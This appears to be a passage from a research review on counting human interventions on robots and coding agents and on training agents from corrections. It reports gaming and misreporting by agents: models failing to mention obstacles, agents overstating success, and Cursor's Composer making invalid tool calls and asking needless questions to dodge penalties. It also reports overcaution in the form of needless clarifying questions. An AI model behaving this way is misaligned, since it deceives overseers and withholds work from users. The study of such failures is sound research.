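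That conclusion holds only for conditions like those in the test. Ankile and colleagues trained HIL-SERL in simulation to put a square nut on a peg. It reached 94 per cent success when the nut started within an area of 0.5 by 11.5 centimetres and the peg's position was fixed, but 2 per cent when the nut could start anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 centimetres and the peg's position also varied. A policy that needs no help in the first setting may need it nearly every time in the second.

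The same policy can score differently from one session to the next. One of Ankile's policies succeeded 29, 23 and 25 times in three sets of 50 attempts. Ankile's team also cites a policy at another laboratory that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of eight from the same starting positions after an unrelated change to the room. A team that tests an old policy in March and a new one in April could mistake this variation for the effect of training.

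Ankile's group therefore tested competing policies in the same session, from the same starting positions and in shuffled order, and hid from the operator which policy was running. For the cable task, they also kept 15 policies from all the rounds until the end and tested them on one set of starting positions, so that they could compare rounds as well as methods.

### Audits and fixed rules

Engineers can't always let a policy fail. A car on a public road needs a safety driver even during a test, so nobody can observe how it would have driven alone. Engineers can instead have a second person review recordings of the stretches where the supervisor did not intervene and count the faults the supervisor missed.

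In the example, the log for ten hours of operation after the rate has halved contains 24 interventions, whether the robot has improved or the supervisor's attention has dropped. If the robot has improved, the supervisor noticed 80 per cent of 30 faults, and a reviewer who finds every missed fault will count 6. If the supervisor's attention has dropped, the supervisor noticed 40 per cent of 60 faults, and the same reviewer will count 36. Even a reviewer who finds only half the missed faults will count 3 in the first case and 18 in the second.

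ARMADA comes closest to this among these studies. Yu, Lv and colleagues compared the detector's alarms with the outcome of each attempt, so they could count failures that triggered no alarm. Because they used the outcome of the whole attempt, they would miss a fault that the robot recovered from, such as knocking something over before a successful grasp.

Teams can also keep the rule for intervening the same in every round. If the supervisor notices 80 per cent of faults throughout and the robot does the same work, a fall from 4.8 to 2.4 interventions an hour means that faults per hour have halved. The time limit in *Habilis-β* and Reward-DAgger's test for stalled progress are rules of this kind. The rules in ThriftyDAgger and ARMADA change during training.

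A fixed rule misses faults it doesn't cover. For example, a time limit detects a robot that gets stuck but not one that scratches the parts and still finishes on time. Rules for people are harder to apply consistently, because a tired operator may notice fewer faults while following the same instructions. Audits or unassisted tests are therefore still needed when the rule is written down.

An intervention rate is easier to interpret when researchers also publish how they decided when to intervene. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* recommends that researchers who publish intervention figures also describe the detector and the data they used to calibrate it, because the figures are very sensitive to the choice of threshold. When people decide when to step in, researchers can publish the instructions those people followed, including any point at which they were told to intervene less.

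## Counting interventions on language-model agents

Companies that build language-model agents now publish intervention figures too. A language model is a neural network trained to continue a text. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programming.

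Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model writes a command to open a file. A surrounding program runs the command and adds the file's contents to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. After about ten commands, the model reports that the test passes, then stops. The model is the policy, each command is an action, and the text so far is the policy's observation. A turn runs from the developer's message until the agent stops, and a session is the whole exchange.

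### Which events resemble a takeover

Luo's operator intervened by touching a mouse. A developer can step in in several ways, some of them after the agent has finished.

| Event | Who decides when it happens | Closest event in robotics |
|---|---|---|
| The user interrupts the agent during a turn | The user | Emergency stop |
| The user refuses an action the agent proposes | A fixed rule calls for the check, and the user decides | Blocked action, as in the Atari experiments |
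| The user writes a correction after a turn | The user | Late correction, with the policy still in control |
| The user edits the work or finishes it by hand | The user | Takeover |
| The user approves a proposed action | A fixed rule calls for the check | None |
| The agent asks a question | The agent | Request for help |

Editing by hand is a takeover in the strict sense, because the person performs the next actions. A written correction is a weaker intervention, since the person only describes what should happen and the agent may get it wrong again. Interruptions, written corrections and edits are all human-gated, while questions from the agent are robot-gated, like ThriftyDAgger's calls for help. Many of these questions don't suggest a lack of skill. When Claude Code stopped without being interrupted, 35 per cent of the stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 12 per cent were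 to request a missing password or other access.

Routine approvals need a separate count. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code by default asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and that people who see many requests stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate at 93 per cent. Since people refuse only about seven requests in 100, counting every request as an intervention would make the agent look about 14 times as dependent on people as counting only refusals. Refusals are also an unreliable count of bad actions, because a tired user may approve some bad actions.

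Another program can also step in before a person does. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes HiSentinel, a small language model that checks each of a coding agent's actions before the action runs. HiSentinel allows it, redirects the agent with written feedback or pauses for human help. It raised task completion by up to 14 per cent on one benchmark and 10 per cent on another. Only the pauses involve a person, so if HiSentinel redirects the agent more often, the number of human interventions could fall even if the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

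### Anthropic's figures

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

The rise in success makes it less likely that the staff had merely stopped paying attention. But it is weaker evidence than a robot's unassisted test, because staff could step in during the sessions that succeeded. The success rate also covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention figure is an average over sessions. Claude itself sorted the sessions by difficulty and judged which had succeeded. If users checked less and complained less, Claude might judge more sessions successful, and both figures would improve without any change in the agent. Anthropic's figures show no sign of this, but they can't rule it out.

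Session length also affects the count. If the average session had shrunk from 20 turns to 12, the rate would have been about 0.27 interventions per turn in both months.

Anthropic also studied members of the public who had signed up since September 2025. Users with around ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9 per cent. Yet experienced users also let it run with fully automatic approval more often, from about 20 per cent of the time among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

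Automatic approval can itself raise the interrupt rate. Suppose that in 100 turns an agent attempts ten actions that any user would object to. A new user who is asked to approve each action refuses five of the ten and interrupts the other five. An experienced user with automatic approval gets no requests, interrupts nine and misses one. The interrupt rate is 5 per cent for the new user and 9 per cent for the experienced one, although the agent is the same.

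Anthropic suggests other reasons for the rise, including that experienced users may have a better sense of when the agent needs them and may give it harder tasks. As tasks became more complex, users interrupted Claude more often and Claude asked questions more often.

Their turns may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that a message from a novice typically set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. If new users were like the novices and experienced users like the experts, the rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would amount to a fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions. This comparison is rough, because the study rated people's expertise in the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

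### Why people interrupt

Anthropic had Claude read a sample of 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons for them. The most common were these.

| Reason for the interruption | Share | Does it mark a fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Usually |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% | No |
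| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

So at least 19 per cent of interruptions had nothing to do with a fault. The largest group includes both corrections of mistakes, such as editing the wrong file, and facts the agent may have had no way to find, such as that the database has moved. Slowness can also be caused by an overloaded server rather than by the agent.

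A peg-inserting robot has one fixed goal during an attempt, so an operator who grips the mouse is nearly always objecting to something the robot did. Developers using coding agents often work out what they want as they go. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined cases where developers objected to an agent's work. In 27 per cent of them the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44 per cent of those misreadings the request had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination and wanted numbered pages, but the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The agent's reading of the request was reasonable, but the developer's objection would still count as an intervention.

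### Counts from public projects

Anthropic's figures describe its own agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside count, based on almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. Most of the data came from Claude Code.

Users interrupted 4.5 per cent of Claude Code's turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They pushed back by message far more often, correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure after about 46 per cent of turns. Interruptions and pushback together affected about half of all turns. Even so, a language model that rated each session's success from 0 to 100 gave 87.5 per cent of sessions at least 50.

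Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns. Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse. The two groups of users differ, and the rules for what counts as a question may differ too.

SWE-chat also links each session to the code that developers saved to the project, so it records what happened after the conversation. Only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived. Developers deleted about 30 per cent and rewrote a few per cent by hand, and the agents overwrote the rest. A count of interruptions would not include the deletions and rewrites.

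The data also suggest that users miss many faults. In 41 per cent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the saved code, a practice known as vibe coding. A security scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents had written the code together. Yet users pushed back at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so the pushback rate did not reveal the difference. Vibe-coded projects may differ in other ways, so less human involvement may not have caused the extra weaknesses. Users also kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding, but Baumann's group could not tell whether the code was better or the users were checking it less.

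Tang and colleagues combined part of SWE-chat with a larger set of logs, for 20,574 sessions in all. They used a language model to search each session for breakdowns that the developer had objected to. The first pass produced 29,896 cases, but a second pass rejected 46 per cent of them, some because they rested on the model's own assessment of the agent's actions rather than a complaint from the developer. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93 per cent genuine.

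The rate of breakdowns fell over time. But the study could count a breakdown only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it left out cases where the developer discarded the work or fixed it by hand without saying so. The conversation showed the problem being resolved in only 9 per cent of the counted breakdowns. Some of the others probably ended in edits that the logs didn't record.

Different measures from the same dataset can support opposite conclusions. Tang's group cites an earlier release of SWE-chat, with 6,000 sessions, in which users pushed back after 41 per cent of turns and 44 per cent of the agents' code survived. In the later release, users pushed back after 46 per cent of turns, which suggests the agents had got slightly worse, but 59 per cent of the code survived, which suggests they had got much better. The later release covers many more projects, so a change in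 the users may explain both differences.

### What carries over from robotics

Here too, a count of interventions needs a stated unit. Anthropic ends a turn when the agent stops, whereas Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a run of command-line activity between two human inputs, then groups turns into sessions to compare them with measures of productivity. Which events count as interventions matters at least as much. SWE-chat has about 13 user messages per session, so its rates imply about 0.6 interruptions per session, or about six if pushback is included. Anthropic's internal figures of 5.4 and 3.3 fall between the two, so they probably include more than interruptions, unless the staff's sessions were unusually long.

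The mix of tasks can also change the count. In Anthropic's larger study, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026, while writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose users intervene six times in a session of fixing code and three times in any other. The average would then fall from 4.0 to 3.6 interventions per session even if the agent had not changed. The work may also have become harder, since the estimated value of the average task rose by 27 per cent over the same period. Harder work would push the count up.

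Engineers can avoid this problem by comparing two versions of an agent at the same time on similar users. *Wink* (2026) reports such a test on a programming platform with thousands of developers. The team added automatic corrections for several kinds of misbehavior, such as an agent reading code by hand after the user had told it to use a review tool. The corrections significantly reduced the number of times engineers intervened per session, and changes in the work over time can't explain the reduction. As with HiSentinel, the result applies to the agent and its corrector together, so the agent alone may have made as many mistakes as before.

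Human effort needs its own measure here too, because a one-word refusal and an hour of rewriting each count as one intervention, and time spent reading the agent's work doesn't count at all. In SWE-chat, the pushback rate was about the same whether people wrote code with the agent or left it all to the agent (vibe coding), but vibe coding sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 saved lines, compared with 5.5 minutes when people and the agent wrote code together. Those times leave out any work the person did before or after the session.

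Unassisted tests are easier to run on software agents than on robots, because engineers can copy an agent and restore its files in seconds. METR, a research organisation, gives agents tasks with no human help and rates each task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. In late 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In real use, only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figure measures how long the agent ran.

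A fully specified test also leaves out the facts and changes of mind that users introduce along the way, which account for many interventions. An agent could pass every such test and still need several messages from a developer who had not decided what to build. Other teams have therefore turned SWE-chat sessions into tests in which a program simulates the user. These tests keep the back-and-forth but depend on how well the program imitates a person.

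### What does not carry over

When an agent's coding session has no interventions, it may only mean that nobody has checked the work yet. Robot operators usually see a fault within seconds, but developers may read an agent's code hours later or never, and a bug may first appear when a customer runs the program. If a colleague who never saw the session finds the bug, the repair goes into a different log.

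One person may also run several agents at once. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes systems in which a coordinating program hands out tasks from a queue to agents working on separate copies of a project. A person steps in only when something fails. If someone supervises five agents for an hour and intervenes three times, the rate is three per hour of the person's time but 0.6 per hour of agent time. Hoque's participants had a similar problem with three robots, but agents can create more agents. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the agent passed at least one task to another agent. If the first agent corrects the second, no human intervention occurs.

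Some agents run with nobody present. Anthropic excludes this non-interactive use from its larger study but describes it as a substantial share of activity. If a company moves its easiest tasks to agents that run overnight, the remaining interactive sessions will be harder and the intervention rate may rise, even though people have less to supervise.

Users can also give up, while a robot operator normally stays until the attempt is over. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of other users' sessions. A novice who leaves after one correction has a lower intervention count than an expert who makes five and gets the work finished.

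It is also harder to tell whether an agent succeeded. A camera can show that a peg is in its hole, but researchers who study agent logs usually have to infer success from the conversation. Anthropic counts a session as a verified success if a model judges that it succeeded and there is firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the user's explicit approval. Its measure of trouble includes the user pushing back, which makes sense for finding difficult sessions but means that interventions partly determine the score. Similarly, when Baumann's group read the 50 lowest-rated sessions in SWE-chat, they found that interruptions that ended the session early were one of the most common problems. If interventions lower a session's rating, ratings will tend to rise when interventions fall, so higher ratings can't independently confirm that the agent has improved.

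### Obstacles that go unmentioned

When people supervise an agent by reading its reports, how often they intervene also depends on what the agent tells them. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models performed about as well as the earlier one on most other alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

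Suppose a manager asks an agent to total a year's sales from 12 monthly files, but the March file is missing. If the agent reports the gap, the manager sends the file, and the log records a correction. If the agent instead presents the sum of the other 11 months as the annual total, the manager may accept it, and the log records no interventions.

Suppose 20 of 100 tasks run into such an obstacle. An agent that reports every one causes 20 interventions. Another agent reports only ten, and users discover two of the other ten themselves, so it causes 12. The second agent's count is 40 per cent lower, but users have unknowingly accepted eight flawed results.

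OpenAI's tests measured what the models reported, not how often users intervened, and the results don't show why omissions became more common. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Such instructions could lead users to intervene more often while making the agent easier to supervise, because users would learn about obstacles they could help with.

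Agents also give inaccurate reports in everyday use. Tang's group found such reports in 23 per cent of the breakdowns it identified, and their share grew while the overall rate of breakdowns fell. The developer noticed and objected in all of these cases. Finding the others requires comparing the agent's reports with the commands it ran and their results. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce examined the SWE-chat sessions for misbehavior and found agents overstating their success in 1.8 per cent of them.

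## Training language-model agents on corrections

An operator who takes over a robot arm gives motion commands, which the robot's policy can learn to copy directly. A developer who corrects a coding agent usually writes a message instead. The agent may act on the message for the rest of the session, but training it to copy the message would teach it to write user messages, not to do the task better. To train on the correction, engineers first have to turn it into a better action for the agent to copy, a preference between two actions, or a reward.

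### One correction, three training targets

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a function that averages a list of numbers. The agent's function divides the total by the count, which crashes if the list is empty, so the developer adds a line that returns 0 in that case. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows how to get all three targets from an edit like this.

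The simplest way to use a developer's edit is to train the agent to produce the edited function given the original request. This is behavioral cloning, and it works well if the edited function is good. But if the developer fixed only a crash and left other flaws, the agent learns those flaws too.

A preference needs a weaker assumption, that the edited function is better than the original. A standard method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, measured against the policy before training. It scores the pair as

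σ(β(log r′ − log r)),

where r′ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of the edited function, r is the same factor for the original, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score starts at 0.5. With β = 1, doubling the edited function's probability and halving the original's raises it to 0.8.

Misra's group bases the reward on the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) that the user inserted, deleted or replaced in the agent's answer. A second model learns to predict this number, and reinforcement learning trains the agent to lower it. The predictions can be wrong for answers unlike any in the data. The size of an edit is also a poor measure of its importance, since renaming a variable in 20 places changes more tokens than closing a security hole with one character. An answer that the user accepts without reading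 gets the best possible count, zero.

Misra and colleagues prove that the best training target depends on the user, the data and the model. They therefore train one policy on each target and choose among the policies during use, with a rule that favours those whose outputs have needed little editing so far but still tries the others. In their tests, this did better than any single target, though a program simulated the user.

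If the developer only writes that an empty list crashes the function, there is no edited version to copy. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, get a target from the model itself. They put the user's follow-up into the original prompt as a hint, then calculate how likely the model would have been to write each token of its original answer. A token's training signal is

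log(probability with the hint / probability without it).

If the hint lowers the probability of the token that begins the division from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal is log(0.25) = −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. Tokens that the hint doesn't affect get a signal near zero. So a single complaint can penalise the faulty part of an answer and leave the rest alone.

The team trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations. A model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) improved from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on a test of following instructions, and improved slightly on the other tests. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8 points on a test of general helpfulness but lost 1 point on hard mathematics and coding questions. The conversations were chats rather than long agent sessions, and the answers in them came from models other than the four being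 trained.

The method also has a problem with corrections that supply new facts. If a user replies that the database has moved, the hint makes the old address less likely, although the agent had no way to know about the move. Training on many such messages could teach the agent to guess.

In a long session, it is harder to find the action that caused a failure. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the software company Cursor, describes a similar use of hints to train its coding agent, Composer. When the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one error among hundreds of calls barely changes the reward for the whole task. The training program therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools at that turn, and moves the agent's probabilities without the reminder towards those it has with it. Training still uses the reward for the whole task as well. The error message marks the exact turn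 of the mistake, which robotics teams have to infer from a late takeover, but many of the faults that users complain about have no such marker.

### A stronger model in the supervisor's place

DAgger needs a good action for every state the learner reaches, and people are slow to provide them. Two studies replaced the person with a stronger language model, which can label actions without needing to control the agent. Both tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. An agent solves a problem if its changes pass hidden tests.

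In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a weaker student model begins each attempt. At a random turn between 0 and 30, a stronger expert model takes over and continues to the end. The expert sees the full history but isn't told that another model wrote the first part.

Lauffer and colleagues kept an attempt only if the final code passed every test. They also dropped attempts with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. As in HG-DAgger, they trained the student only on the expert's turns. The table shows results for a 32-billion-parameter student with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert.

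| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting student | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert demonstrations | 36.0% |
| 961 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts | 39.0% |
| 2,000 demonstrations and 961 corrected attempts | 40.0% |
| Without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Training on the student's turns as well | 31.8% |

Corrected attempts helped more than additional demonstrations, as DAgger's theory predicts. The gap between 36 and 40 per cent is 20 problems. Filtering out repetitive attempts mattered even though the filter removed fewer than 4 per cent of attempts, all of which had passed the tests. An agent can read the same file repeatedly and still solve an easy problem, and training on that attempt teaches it to repeat itself. With a 7-billion-parameter student, leaving out this filter made the student worse than before training, while including the student's own turns made no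 difference.

The team also compared early, middle and late switches. The success rates were 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 per cent. The spread amounts to eight problems and could easily be chance. Because the switches were random, their timing carried no information about the student's mistakes, so the study tests the value of an expert's actions in situations the student has created, but not the value of knowing when a supervisor would step in.

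Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original algorithm in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, a weighted coin toss decided whether the student or a stronger teacher acted, and the teacher supplied the label either way. The teacher's chance of acting was 100 per cent in the first round, 80 per cent in the second and 60 per cent in the remaining three. The researchers kept every attempt that ended in a valid submission, even if the code failed the tests.

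The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher had 30 billion. The team could run 466 of the 500 problems.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Copying the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student acts alone and learns to match the teacher's probabilities | 23.4% | 26.2% |
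| Student starts and teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Coin toss at each turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The coin-toss version beat the best method outside the DAgger family by 3.9 points (about 18 problems) with the smaller student and 3.6 points (about 17 problems) with the larger. Reinforcement learning was at a disadvantage because it used only 293 training problems, while the other methods drew on more than 2,300.

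Much of the gain over the untrained 4B model came from learning to submit a solution. The untrained model submitted one in only 52 per cent of its attempts, and about 21 per cent of those solutions worked. After learning to copy the teacher, it submitted one in 98 per cent of attempts, and 23 per cent of those worked. After coin-toss training, it submitted equally often and 28 per cent of its solutions worked, so their quality had improved too.

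Copying used 684 attempts, while the coin-toss method collected up to 2,560 before filtering. But when Li, Qiang and colleagues matched the amount of training data on a 100-problem subset, the coin-toss method still solved 26 problems, compared with 19 for copying.

The student got little practice working alone. When the teacher takes 60 per cent of turns, the chance that the student takes any given run of five turns unaided is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. The original DAgger reduces the expert's share towards zero. The team kept the teacher's share high because a weak student working alone soon gets stuck, and the teacher's labels are then wasted on hopeless situations.

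These are small models. *Learning When and How to Intervene* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 60 per cent of a 50-problem sample of the same benchmark without help. The approach also depends on having a better model to learn from. Developers of the strongest agents don't have one, so they would need people or some cheaper source to supply the corrections.

### Training away needless questions

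*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used a program as the supervisor. The agent sees a one-line request and three items, and it must either act on an item or ask a question. If the request is to send the draft addressed to Sam and there is only one such draft, asking a question wastes the user's time. Each request also appears, in the same words, with a different set of items that justifies a question.

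The overseer, a supervising program, has the correct item for each clear request. When the agent asks a needless question, the overseer intervenes and records the correct action. The study required models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, and only five of 13 model families did. Four of these asked needlessly about 84 to 90 per cent of the time, and the fifth, Phi-4, about 36 per cent.

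To find the source of the questions inside each model, the team first trained a simple classifier to detect from the model's internal activity whether it was about to ask one. Shifting the activity in one layer along the direction the classifier had found turned 72 to 100 per cent of needless questions into actions. In every model family except Phi-4, the activity also correctly represented the request as clear, so the fault lay in how the model used that information.

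They then trained each model on the overseer's corrections in two ways. Cloning adjusted all the layers, and a localised edit adjusted only the layers around the one that controlled the decision. A model passed if interventions and the overseer's burden both fell by at least half, justified questions fell by no more than ten in about 100, and general ability fell by no more than five points.

| Model | Localised edit | Cloning |
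|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Passed 3 of 3 runs | Passed 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | Passed 0 of 1 | Passed 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Passed 0 of 3 | Passed 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | Passed 1 of 3 | Passed 3 of 3 |

Cloning is the better default on these results, but it isn't always safe. On Qwen, both methods cut the burden by 78 to 86 per cent, but cloning failed because it also removed 11 to 14 justified questions. After the localised edit, gemma never asked anything, even when it had to guess. The team wrote down two rules for predicting which method would suit a model, and both failed on new models.

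The overseer's burden is

B = (W + 2I)/N,

where N is the number of attempts, W the number the overseer watches and I the number of interventions. The overseer watches less as its trust in the agent grows, and failures it doesn't watch cost nothing. In one run with Phi-4, it watched 61 of 200 attempts and intervened in ten, so B was (61 + 20)/200 = 0.405. After the localised edit, it intervened in five and B was 0.290. The burden had fallen by 28 per cent, interventions by half, and all failures, watched or not, by 64 per cent. The model failed the test on burden alone, largely because most of the burden was watching.

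The training labels and the test scores come from the same rule, so a model could learn any mistakes in the rule and score well for them. Zavattari and colleagues acknowledge that there is no second judge. They argue in defence that the test requests are new, the overseer watches only some of them, and the score includes a penalty for watching. The score therefore differs from the training error, but it still depends on the same rule.

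An annotator who took no part in the team's own labelling judged 60 attempts without seeing the correct answers, and agreed closely with the rule. The agreement score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, up from 0.79 before the team corrected three answers that the annotator had mistyped. In another blind test, the annotator compared attempts from before and after steering, a method that shifts the model's activity while it runs. The annotator found 81 per cent fewer interventions after steering, and the rule found 87 per cent fewer.

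So the rule recognises needless questions about as well as people do, which is unsurprising in a task this simple. The blind comparison covered only steering, so the results for cloning and localised edits still depend on the rule. The rule also accepts any question about an unclear request, even one that offers the user an option that doesn't exist. All the remaining disagreements with the annotators involved such questions, so a model could learn to ask worse questions without losing points.

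Some faults can be fixed without training. Models in an earlier version of the set-up repeated a question the user had already answered in 45 to 67 per cent of attempts, because the surrounding program hadn't shown them their own question. Once it did, the repeated questions disappeared in both models the team tested, though cloning later brought them back in Qwen.

### Correcting the agent as it works

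An automatic supervisor can also guide an agent during a task without changing its weights. *Wink* describes a program at Meta that periodically checks an agent's recent steps for loops, failed tool calls and departures from instructions, and adds written guidance when it finds them. In cases where the program intervened once, another language model judged that the agent stopped the misbehavior and made progress 91 per cent of the time.

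The effect on how often people intervened was much smaller. In a 15-day test that gave the program to half of the traffic, engineers intervened 4.2 per cent less often per session. The recovery rate overstates the benefit because some agents would have recovered anyway. In a separate comparison, guidance lowered the share of checks that found misbehavior from 18.6 to 15.1 per cent. Such a program also can't prevent interventions caused by a change of plan. Sometimes the guidance led an agent to stop and ask the user what to do, which was justified but added a turn. In more than a third of the failed recoveries that the team examined, the agent had ignored the guidance.

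*Learning When and How to Intervene* trains a model, HiSentinel, to decide whether to intervene when an action's outcome is not yet known. During training, a larger teacher model also receives a record of what happened next and assesses whether an intervention was worthwhile. HiSentinel learns to match that assessment from the earlier steps alone. GPT-5.5 labelled the examples using human-written guidelines, and human reviewers rejected a quarter of the proposed interventions.

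One agent solved 22 of 50 problems with HiSentinel and 15 without it. HiSentinel intervened 242 times, and the team judged 109 interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. The agent solved 17 problems with a version trained without hindsight, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors. The agent can often ignore a false alarm and carry on, but when an error is missed, the agent goes ahead with it.

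Minor changes can shift a result on 50 problems. When the team reused stored calculations to save time, which should barely have changed HiSentinel's decisions, the agent solved 18 problems instead of 22. HiSentinel also improved two other agents, so the gain was probably not all luck.

### Training on what users accept

Companies with many users can collect corrections without asking for them. *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes how Augment Code trained its code completion model on developers' ordinary actions in the editor. Dong reports that this helped as much as doubling the model's size and using ten times as much fine-tuning data.

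Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give more detail about a similar system. Cursor Tab suggests a developer's next edit, and the developer presses the Tab key to accept it. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

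0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only if p is above 25 per cent. With no reward for acceptance, the model would do best by never suggesting anything, much as the lander avoided every stop by staying in the air.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of work, users accepted about the same number of suggestions as before. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions distract people, but the acceptance rate alone would make the model look much more useful than before.

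A user's silence is harder to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that counts a suggestion as rejected if the developer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A developer who is still reading a long suggestion could therefore be recorded as rejecting it.

Cursor later applied the approach to its agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues turn users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a test against the earlier version, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.3 per cent more often, and users sent 3.1 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages.

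Composer also learned two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. At first, the training program discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures weren't penalized. The team fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

The second way was to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, which Composer learned to do because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Suppose the reward is 1 for a good edit, −1 for a bad one and 0 for a question. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of success then gets 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking gets a higher reward even if the request is perfectly clear. Composer's reward never shifted back in favour of editing, and the share of turns with edits fell steeply. The team noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

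This is the clearest case so far of a deployed language-model agent doing what RLIF's landers did. A count of rejected edits would have shown an improvement while the agent did less. Cursor doesn't report how long the problem lasted or how many users it affected.

### Which remedies carry over

HIL-SERL rewarded its robots for finishing the task, which kept them from avoiding work. Coding agents can earn a similar reward by passing tests, which use fewer resources and are more exact than a camera-based success detector. But the reward has to cover everything that matters. When Cursor deleted features from projects and had Composer 2.5 rebuild them, the agent once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. The repetitive attempts in Lauffer's work also passed their tests. Most requests from real users come without tests that could settle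 whether the agent did what the user wanted.

RIFT's remedy, keeping the new policy close to the prior policy, can be applied here with almost no changes. Misra and colleagues add the same kind of penalty, with weight β, to the editing cost. The best policy then has the same form as RIFT's, with the expected editing cost in place of the chance of an intervention. The penalty limits the shift from editing to asking questions but does not remove the incentive for it. For example, suppose an agent's prior policy is to edit 90 per cent of the time and ask 10 per cent, and editing carries an unfair extra cost of 0.2. The best policy still edits 88 per cent of the time with β = 1, but only 55 per cent with β = 0.1.

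Keeping an agent close to its prior also preserves the prior's faults. Most of the models in Zavattari's study started out asking needlessly more than four times in five, and keeping them close to that behaviour would defeat the purpose of training. The remedy suits an agent that already behaves well and needs small corrections.

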